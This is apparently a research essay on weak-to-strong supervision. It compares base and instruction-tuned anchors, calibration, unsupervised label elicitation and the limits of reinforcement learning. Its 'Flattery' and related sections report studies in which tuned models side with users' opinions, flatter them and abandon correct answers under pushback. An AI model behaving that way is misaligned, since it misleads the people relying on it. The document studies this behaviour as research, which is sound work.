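Students with much weaker supervisors often peaked in accuracy within the first pass through the data, so Burns and colleagues measured how much a better stopping point would have helped. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels was highest raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the final model and about 10 points over stopping by agreement with the weak labels. If the supervisor and the strong ceiling are 20 points of accuracy apart, 15 points of PGR equals three points of accuracy.

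On reward modelling, using correct labels to choose when to stop training typically added about five points of PGR, beyond the gain from first training the student to predict the text of the conversations. Some of this benefit may be luck, because the highest of many noisy accuracy scores tends to be an overestimate.

Burns and colleagues describe using correct labels to decide when to stop training as cheating, since a developer who relies on weak labels does not have correct ones. Weak labels are a poor substitute because agreement with them can keep rising while accuracy falls. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of true-or-false questions. Early in training, the student gives the supervisor's answer on 90% of the questions the supervisor gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Later, these rates rise to 95% and 60%. Agreement with the supervisor has then risen from 70% to 81%, while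 the student's accuracy has fallen from 78% to 73%.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the weak labels | 70% | 81% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 73% |

A developer who stops by agreement would choose the later student, which is five points less accurate.

A small set of correct labels would help developers choose when to stop training, but it may need to be larger than they expect. If a tenth of the student's answers change between two points in training, developers need over 400 labelled questions to distinguish a three-point difference in accuracy from chance. They could also find a good stopping time on a task with known answers and reuse it, but Oliveira and Paquette's results suggest that this could fail if the two tasks differ in complexity. The confidence loss partly avoids the problem, since students trained with it overfit less and depend less on when training stops.

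Burns and colleagues trained their chess students for five passes through the weakly labelled puzzles, without early stopping. The length of training may help explain why some students ended up worse than their zero-shot versions.

### Changes in outputs predict forgetting better than changes in weights

Adapter rank and training time limit how the student's weights can change, but a small change in weights can produce a large change in predictions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

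The average KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the new task's questions, D_KL(f_0 ‖ f), was the best predictor of forgetting and explained 96% of its variation. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%, and changes in the activations explained 52% to 55%. The rank of the weight change explained none of the variation, because every training method tested produced full-rank changes. In language models with three billion parameters, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

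Shenfeld and colleagues used this result to explain why models trained by reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, forgot less than models fine-tuned on given answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning writes its own answers and learns from the ones that score well, so it tends to settle on good answers it was already likely to give. Fine-tuning can push it toward correct answers it would rarely have written. When the researchers fine-tuned the small network on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

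For a weakly supervised student, this suggests having the supervisor grade the student's own answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. The student would probably keep more of its other abilities, although it would still learn to write whatever the supervisor wrongly approves. The advantage should be smaller on true-or-false questions, which have only one correct answer.

A developer can measure the KL divergence without correct labels, so it could serve as a warning that the student is losing other skills, but it cannot show whether the student is learning the truth. If a student raises its probability for a candidate answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the divergence is 1.03 nats whether the student has corrected its own mistake or copied one from its supervisor.

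## Base model or instruction-tuned model as the anchor?

The KL divergence depends on which model supplies f_0, and developers can usually choose between a base model, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version released for chat.

Given a SciQ question and a candidate answer, a base model predicts the text likely to come next, which may be a verdict on the answer or another exam question. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, had to discard replies in which models, mostly base ones, went on to invent their own questions. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the base version of Mistral 7B did not name any of the options on up to a tenth of the four-option questions.

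An instruction-tuned model nearly always answers prompts. Its developers first fine-tune it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then usually train it toward replies that people prefer. A student anchored to this model stays close to what those developers and raters liked, as well as to what the model learned in pretraining.

### Accuracy without task training

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained one was much better. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions. If the gain is real, an instruction-tuned anchor helps most on questions about popular misconceptions, where sceptics trust pretrained beliefs least.

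*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pairs of open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The tuned models used their normal chat format. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured within groups of predictions with similar confidence.

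| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base calibration error | Tuned calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base version, and the smaller model in each family gained more. But on the harder MMLU-Pro, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) found that only three of seven tuned models beat their base versions, while the other four did slightly worse.

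*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that large base models often match or beat their instruction-tuned versions at mathematics. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of a set of grade-school problems, compared with 91.5% for the tuned version. But the test counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded, which favors models whose answers vary more. An anchor contributes its average prediction, so a right answer that appears once in 20 attempts helps the student little.

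Base models also need more help from the prompt. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models' zero-shot answers were often no better than guesses, even with a highly optimised prompt.

### Why tuning damages calibration

The main argument for a base anchor is that tuning raised calibration error in every pair in the table. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the same change in GPT-4.

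Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated predictions. Take all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Let P be their total probability under the model and Q their share of the training text. Now multiply each of their probabilities by s and rescale everything to sum to one. The cross-entropy loss changes by

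log(1 + (s − 1)P) − Q log s,

and the slope of this expression at s = 1 is P − Q. If the model gives these outputs too much probability, a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. Training should therefore remove the excess, as long as the model can make such a simple adjustment.

This argument implies that the model is calibrated to its training text, including the myths in it. The model can therefore be well calibrated on exam questions, where most texts agree with the answer key, but poorly calibrated on misconceptions.

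Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a base model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 on a group of questions it cannot tell apart, and 60% of the candidate answers are true. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.6 for answering "true" and 0.4 for answering "false". With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, the student that maximizes reward minus the penalty multiplies the odds of "true" by e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55, which raises its probability to 0.99. That probability no longer measures how likely the answer is to be right, because training has shifted it toward the answer with the higher average reward.

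Kalai and colleagues add that benchmarks encourage guessing. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Post-training makes calibration much worse. Hu and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.07 for base models on MMLU-Pro and 0.33 to 0.66 for tuned ones. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of their Gemma models rose from about 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical log-odds of a model's first choice over its second by two to twenty. If tuning multiplies the log-odds of a true-or-false prediction by ten, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.98.

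Most of the increase in calibration error comes from the tuning itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that without the chat format, the tuned models' average calibration error was still 0.13 higher than the base models'. The chat format added only about 0.03. All six tuned models also had worse Brier scores (the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome), so the base models gave better probabilities even though they chose the right answer less often.

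Question format affects both kinds of anchor. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models whether a given answer was true, which is close to the usual weak-to-strong task. Calibration error averaged 0.10 for base models and 0.29 for tuned ones in chat format. Tuned models were about 16 percentage points more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it came from the user, so a developer should put the candidate answer in the user's message. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models of every size are well calibrated on short answers but underconfident when they reason step by step first, so a base anchor should answer immediately.

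### An overconfident anchor meets a contrary label

Suppose a tuned model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of a group of candidate answers, but only 80% of them are correct. A calibrated anchor would give each one 0.80. The table shows the product of each prediction and two weak labels that contradict it.

| Anchor | Label of 0.3 | Label of 0.1 | Label needed to overturn the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
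| 0.99 (overconfident) | 0.98 | 0.92 | below 0.01 |
| 0.80 (calibrated) | 0.63 | 0.31 | below 0.20 |

For the label of 0.3, the odds are 99 × 3/7 = 42.4 with the overconfident anchor and 4 × 3/7 = 1.7 with the calibrated one. Both targets give the anchor's answer a probability above 50%, but the first probability is far too high. If the supervisor is calibrated on balanced questions and its errors are independent of the anchor's, only 63% of these candidates are correct.

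About 69 of every 100 candidates with a label of 0.1 are false. The label overturns the calibrated anchor's prediction but not the overconfident anchor's, so a student trained with the overconfident anchor learns that all 100 are true.

A developer with a few hundred correct labels can fix much of this overconfidence by dividing the tuned model's log-odds by a constant chosen using those labels. Dividing by 3.3, for example, turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.80 without changing any of the model's answers. This works only if the tuned model still assigns its highest probabilities where it is most often right. Without labels, a developer could use an existing method, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, that calibrates a tuned model by comparing it with its better-calibrated base.

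Another option is to average the weights of the two versions and use the result as the anchor. Hu and colleagues combined the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B using a close variant of linear averaging. A mixture with 30% of the weight on the base scored 33.0% on the graduate-level science questions, compared with 31.5% for the base and 29.1% for the tuned model. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. They chose this mixture based on its test results, so the accuracy gain may be partly luck, but the improvement in calibration is too large for luck to explain. Mixtures closer to the base were more likely to produce toxic text.

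### Sensitivity to the prompt

Yao and colleagues added a sentence about the answer before each question and measured how much it changed the model's log-odds. Even "One of the listed options is B" raised the probability of B in every base and tuned model they tested. This sentence had at least half the effect of telling the model that a professor had chosen B.

When a user suggested a wrong answer, tuned models changed their answers less often than base models, but the suggestion moved their log-odds at least as much. They switched less often because they started out more confident. A sentence that shifts the log-odds by 1 can move a base prediction from 0.62 to 0.38, reversing the answer, while a tuned prediction goes from 0.993 to 0.982. Recalibrating the tuned anchor would therefore remove some of its apparent stability.

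This is only indirect evidence about neutral rewording, since the sentences pointed to an answer. But it does show that a developer should keep the weak label out of the anchor's prompt. If the prompt includes the label, the anchor's prediction has already shifted toward it, so combining that prediction with the label counts the label twice.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Many researchers attribute it to preference training, in which models learn from human raters who like agreement. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at each stage of training. The table compares the base and final versions.

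| Share of replies | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 65.9% → 42.6% | 78.4% → 67.9% | 59.0% → 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.4% → 91.7% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 72.1% → 93.5% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 41.2% → 74.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

On the opinion questions, a score of 50% means the model sided with and against users equally often. Base models already leaned toward the user, and tuning made them lean much further. Most of the increase came before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The developers' choice of example replies may therefore matter more than the raters. However, many of those examples were written by other chat models that had gone through preference training.

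The first row of the table conflicts with the results of Yao and colleagues. In their tests, most base models kept a correct answer when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", whereas every tuned model dropped correct answers more often than its base did. Yang and colleagues instead used increasingly detailed rebuttals, some with justifications and citations. A base model that treats claims in its prompt as evidence would probably give way to these more readily than to a bare objection.

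Giving in to pushback hardly matters for an anchor that answers each question once, with no user present. Flattery matters more in reward modelling, where the student judges chatbot replies, some of which flatter the user. It also matters when the student will become an assistant, because a penalty for moving away from a flattering anchor makes it harder for the student to become more candid.

### Counting the same raters twice

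When people supply the weak labels, a tuned anchor may already contain their biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how raters' preference for agreement enters a model trained with a KL penalty. Suppose a base model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and a reward model fitted to such raters gives agreeing replies 0.5 more reward than others. With beta at 0.5, the optimal tuned model multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/0.5) = 2.72, raising agreement to 54%.

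Now a developer collects new preference labels from people with the same bias. A student anchored to the base model will again agree 54% of the time. A student anchored to the tuned model starts from 54%, and the new reward multiplies the odds again, raising agreement to 76%. This second multiplication also strengthens whatever the raters judge correctly, so it does harm only where they are wrong.

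Shapira and colleagues show that the bias has little effect when the anchor is nearly certain. If the base model agrees with a false belief only 1% of the time, one round of training raises this to 2.7% and a second to about 7%. Where the bias does matter, they derive a penalty on agreement to subtract from the reward. The resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned model among all models that are no more sycophantic than the base.

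A base model is the more independent anchor because it has had no direct training on raters' preferences. Tuned models from different developers also tend to share more errors with one another than base models do. But the label "base" is not always reliable. In SmolLM3, most of the increase in agreement with users' opinions came during mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and instruction tuning. Some developers count that stage as part of pretraining, so a released base model may include it.

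### Moving the base model toward the task without labels

Generative fine-tuning offers a compromise between base and instruction-tuned models for reward modelling. In this extra step, Burns and colleagues trained the base student on the text of chatbot conversations before giving it weak labels. The idea came from earlier work in which a language model learned to represent sentiment clearly by training on online reviews that weren't labelled as positive or negative.

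Instruction tuning trains a model on replies that a developer considers good. Generative fine-tuning ignores the rankings and trains on all the replies, including those that raters ranked lowest. It raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. When correct labels were also used to choose when to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%, close to the results on language tasks and chess.

Information about preferences may still have leaked in, because people or stronger models may have written some of the replies. Suppose a stronger model wrote 70% of them and raters usually preferred its replies. A student trained to predict the text would learn to give replies in that model's style a higher probability, and so would favour the preferred replies without training on any rankings. Giving the ceiling model the same extra training does not remove this leak. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment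 with replies written only by weaker models.

They started the student from the adapted model but did not penalise later departures from it. As a fixed anchor, the adapted model might suit reward modelling better than either released version, since it would be adapted to the conversation format without having been trained directly on earlier raters' choices.

### The missing experiment

No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same student on the same weak labels. Burns et al., Goel et al. and Lang et al. all started from pretrained students. Somerstep et al. used chat models such as GPT-4o-mini, but their tasks and methods were too different for a comparison of the results to show much about the choice of student.

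A useful experiment would pair each kind of student with each kind of anchor, because the two choices could have separate effects. For example, a base student might learn more from a recalibrated tuned anchor than from its own zero-shot predictions. The experiment should report accuracy as well as PGR, since the two kinds of student would have different ceilings.

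## Can pretrained beliefs guide a student where no person knows the answer?

Researchers tested nearly every anchor described so far on questions with known answers. Weak supervision matters most when nobody at hand can supply the answer, which can happen for three reasons:

- The answer is in human text, but the labeller doesn't know it. A lawyer who labels answers about drug interactions would often be in this position.
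- Nobody has written the answer down, but it follows from patterns in the text. A model might infer an author's age from word choice, for instance.
- The answer is new. A model reached it through reinforcement learning or search, as with a proof of an open problem.

Anchoring a student to the base model plausibly helps when the pretraining text contains the answer, since the base model could have learned it there. When the answer only follows from that text, anchoring helps if the base model's predictions already reflect the inference, which they may not. When the answer came from later training, anchoring may pull the student away from it, because the base model's predictions predate that training.

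### Labels that predict one another

The most extreme way to trust pretrained beliefs is to discard the supervisor and let the model label its own training data. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues did this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels D with a high score:

U(D) = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

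P is the probability the pretrained model gives to label y_i on question x_i when its prompt contains the other examples and their labels. The sum measures mutual predictability, I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets their balance. Suppose four labels follow a rule the model recognises, and it gives each one a probability of 0.9 given the other three. The sum is 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels follow no such rule and each gets 0.5, the sum is −2.77. Marking every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict, so the I(D) term penalises contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked true.

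Nobody can check every possible set of labels, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the current ones, and fix any contradictions.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The last two steps repeat, and the search can correct labels it assigned earlier. The table compares the results for Llama 3 base models.

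| Task | Zero-shot | With ICM labels | With outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA answers | about 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Solutions to school maths problems | about 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Better of two chatbot replies | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label each) |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | about 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

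The blog task is the closest to a question people cannot answer. Five annotators scored 60% on the test posts, and their labels for the training posts were only 53.8% correct. Prompting the model with their labels brought out much less of its ability than prompting it with ICM's labels.

On TruthfulQA, one model was right about 60% of the time when asked directly and 91% of the time after training on labels it had produced itself. Prompting can therefore miss much of what a model knows. An output anchor made from the prompted answers would have discouraged most of the improvement. A developer might do better to elicit the model's knowledge first and use the resulting predictions as f_0.

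The search did poorly in preliminary runs when Wen and colleagues started every example with its zero-shot label, because it often got stuck near those labels. Their version for large datasets also starts with the model's own labels, but it then repeatedly trains the model on part of the data and relabels the rest. A poor start therefore need not ruin the result if the method can move far enough from it.

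They used the large-scale version to label 5,000 pairs of replies with a Claude 4 Sonnet base model, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. The assistant matched one trained on the company's production-grade human labels, as scored by another Anthropic reward model, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on maths and code. But when Sonnet reward models were trained on 5,000 examples each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained without them.

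Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM had to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which the preferred one always contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The preference was only in the supervisor's labels, so ICM could not have found it by searching the model's pretrained beliefs.

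### A low bar for matching correct labels

Later work suggests that the search matters less than the results imply. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels into the prompt, which recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correct examples. Since the random labels contained no information about the answers, much of the gap came from not making the task and its format clear to the models. Another method, which needs little compute and can start from zero-shot predictions, fed the model's predictions back into its prompt twice and removed contradictions. It recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

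Some of the low zero-shot scores may also come from a trailing space in the prompt, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels by more.

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, because the consistency check used the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their true labels matched. For example, four of the wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, so all four had to get the same label. Since at most one could be true, a model could correctly label them all false without using any information about the cities.

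Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On the chatbot replies, ICM's labels reached about 75% accuracy and then collapsed to about 46%, and a developer without correct labels would not have known when to stop. Label-free methods easily matched fine-tuning on correct labels only when the training sets were small. When the data grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly ten points, while the label-free methods mostly gained less, stayed level or collapsed. The larger sets probably taught the models something new, which elicitation cannot do.

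### When another feature is more salient than truth

Coherent labels can be false. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to questions of opinion, where the right label is whatever a given group would choose. It reports 71.7% accuracy on a set of opinions from different countries, against 71.2% with correct labels, and similarly close results on two other sets. ICM can therefore be roughly as effective as correct labels at recovering what a group believes. If those beliefs are false but consistent with each other, the labels can still be highly coherent, and they may be those of a human simulator. The theory of Qiu and colleagues gives a guarantee only when the pretrained prior is close to the process that generates the true answers.

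Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature competes with truth. They compared prompts and linear probes that used no labels, along with a probe trained on correct labels for an easy task (judging the sizes of numbers). In one test, a Llama model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than two.

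The next test used public statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Even when the prompt was about factual correctness, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only combinations of many probes avoided this. In comments from a news site, the labels similarly matched toxicity better than sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about the latter.

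Many real datasets are also unbalanced. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Guessing would give 50%. Only the probe trained on number comparisons, which had never used the unbalanced data, exceeded 75%. It reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

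None of the methods reliably separated questions with a right answer from questions of value. They were often as confident about political claims as about school maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that the method which feeds predictions back into the prompt ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A developer who used such labels as an anchor would give the student confident targets on questions that have no correct answer.

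Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they used the feedback method as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. Unless the supervisor shares the political bias, a student trained on weak labels has an advantage over the feedback method and ICM, because even labels that are often wrong carry some information about which feature the supervisor means. Without correct labels, nobody would notice the failure from the training results.

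### Answers that leak through pretraining

Success on a familiar benchmark may also come from pretraining leakage, where the pretraining text contains the test questions, or close variants, along with the answers. The base model then looks like a good anchor because people had already answered the questions. Leakage is harmless if the developer only wants answers that exist somewhere in text but that the labeller doesn't know, but it misleads a developer who wants to know how well the method would work on questions nobody has answered.

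Wen and colleagues offer some evidence against leakage in their tests: zero-shot accuracy was near chance, they had changed the question format, and the assistant's training data was not in the pretraining text. The first argument is weak, because their own results show that a model can have learned the answers and still do poorly when asked directly. The blog posts came from a public collection that includes bloggers' self-reported details, so leakage is possible there too. Even so, predicting a blogger's gender comes closest to a task whose answers nobody had written down, since a model can do well by learning how men and women tend to write.

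In the vision test from OpenAI's original weak-to-strong study, AlexNet labelled photographs for DINO. The test was meant to rule out this kind of leakage, since DINO had learned from images alone and no category label could have leaked into its pretraining. The table also includes a smaller DINO network. Each student trained on 40,000 photographs and was tested on another 10,000.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
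|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO network | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger DINO network | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat their supervisor although their pretraining used no labels, so pretraining can help with answers that were not in the pretraining data. DINO had no category predictions to serve as an anchor, so the help came from its features. When an answer follows from patterns that a model has learned but not expressed in words, keeping its features may be more useful than keeping its answers. However, the test used photographs of things people can name, so it doesn't show whether pretraining also helps with questions that people cannot answer.

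### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning can in principle find answers that no text contains, because a program checks each attempt and rewards the correct ones. But if in practice it only makes the base model's own solutions more frequent, anchoring the student to that model need not hurt its performance much.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also gave high probability to the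 trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models use the base model's existing reasoning paths more often but adds no new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions does add some.

A large k can make a base model look more capable than it is. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Yue and colleagues acknowledged this risk and read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of six hard AIME problems that the base model solved, five had at least one correctly reasoned solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

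Other studies found exceptions. According to *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat its starting model on AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024, although the starting model overtook it on an easier set. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) examines ProRL, a small model given unusually long reinforcement learning. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% and its base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. Across six other pairs of models, the trained model could still solve 93% to 99% of the problems its base model could solve, and few new ones.

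*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that pass@256 can fall even as a model learns to solve new problems. During training, the model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Updating the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updating on problems with more successes could lower it.

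Such hard problems usually teach a model nothing. In the common training method GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt's influence on training is

(r_i − r̄)/(σ + ε),

where r_i is its reward, r̄ the group's average reward, σ the standard deviation and ε a tiny constant. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the influence is zero. With a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts fails completely 92% of the time.

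Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got past the limit that Yue and colleagues found. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning left it half a point below. But the teacher supplied what the base model lacked, and a developer has no such teacher for a problem that nobody can solve. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a conditional consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can already do, but may add new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

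### Why training recipes drop the KL term

In theory, a student trained with a KL penalty can still learn solutions that are rare in the base model. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and the penalty's weight, beta, is 0.05. The best student multiplies the base model's odds of success by e^(1/0.05), or about 485 million. If the base model finds a solution once in a million attempts, the student finds it 99.8% of the time. If the base model finds it once in a trillion attempts, the student finds it only about once in 2,000. As solutions get rarer, training is likely to fail long before the penalty becomes the obstacle, because no attempt succeeds and so none is rewarded.

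Real training doesn't find this ideal student, though, and its changes can be far from the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a four-billion-parameter Qwen model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They let the base model write its solutions but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models disagreed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

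The changes were few but added a lot of KL divergence. Solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 249 tokens in each were substitutions. Any token other than the base model's most likely one has a probability of at most 0.5, so forcing it adds at least 0.69 nats, and the whole solution is at least 172 nats from the base model. Raising the success rate on a problem from 10% to 18% would take only about 0.03 nats if training favoured the base model's own correct solutions. Even at a beta of 0.0005, a penalty on the whole solution would therefore have ruled out this way of raising accuracy, mostly because of changes in how the solution unfolds.

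The substitutions also suggest a way to anchor a student more selectively. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system, in which the trained model supplied 4% of the tokens and the base model wrote the rest, solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Leaving most tokens to the base model preserved variety that full training had lost, but the method takes a lot of compute because both models run at every step.

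Yue and colleagues followed two published recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero, in removing the KL term from their training runs so that it would not constrain learning. In a separate comparison, they added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower, the opposite of what one would expect if the penalty preserved the base model's variety. They do not explain this result, which comes from a single comparison.

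A developer can also keep the penalty but periodically make the current student the new anchor. Each reset multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/beta) again. The penalty then limits how far the student moves between resets, which may keep training stable, but it no longer limits how far the student ends up from the base model.

Dropping the KL penalty makes sense when a program checks the answers, because there are few wrong rewards to guard against. When the rewards come from a weak supervisor, dropping it would also let the student learn whatever the supervisor wrongly approves. The success of these recipes on mathematics and code therefore doesn't justify removing the penalty when people or small models supply the labels.

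### A proof that no text contained

AI systems have now proved results that no person knew. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified a proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The studies of base-model limits used far smaller models on problems with known answers, so they could not have settled what a system like Claude can do. The proof does not show how much of the result came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, search or Alpöge's guidance.

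A base model asked whether the hypothesis was true would probably have said yes, because most mathematicians who wrote about it thought so. Anchoring a student to that answer would have done no harm, though the answer would have reflected opinion rather than knowledge. But an anchor would have made the proof much harder to learn. Even if a base model gave every correct token a probability of 0.9, it would write a particular 1,000-token passage with a probability of about e^(−105), and this proof ran to 17 million lines. With one reward at the end and beta at 0.05, the penalty would let the proof's probability rise by a factor of only e^20. Rewarding each step that Lean accepts would ease the problem, since the probability could then rise by that factor at every step.

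If a developer fine-tunes a model on weak labels after reinforcement learning, the anchor should be the model as it was just before that fine-tuning. Its predictions include what it discovered through reinforcement learning, and a penalty toward the base model would penalize the student for keeping those discoveries. Models are often overconfident after reinforcement learning, so the developer would still need to recalibrate the anchor on questions with known answers.
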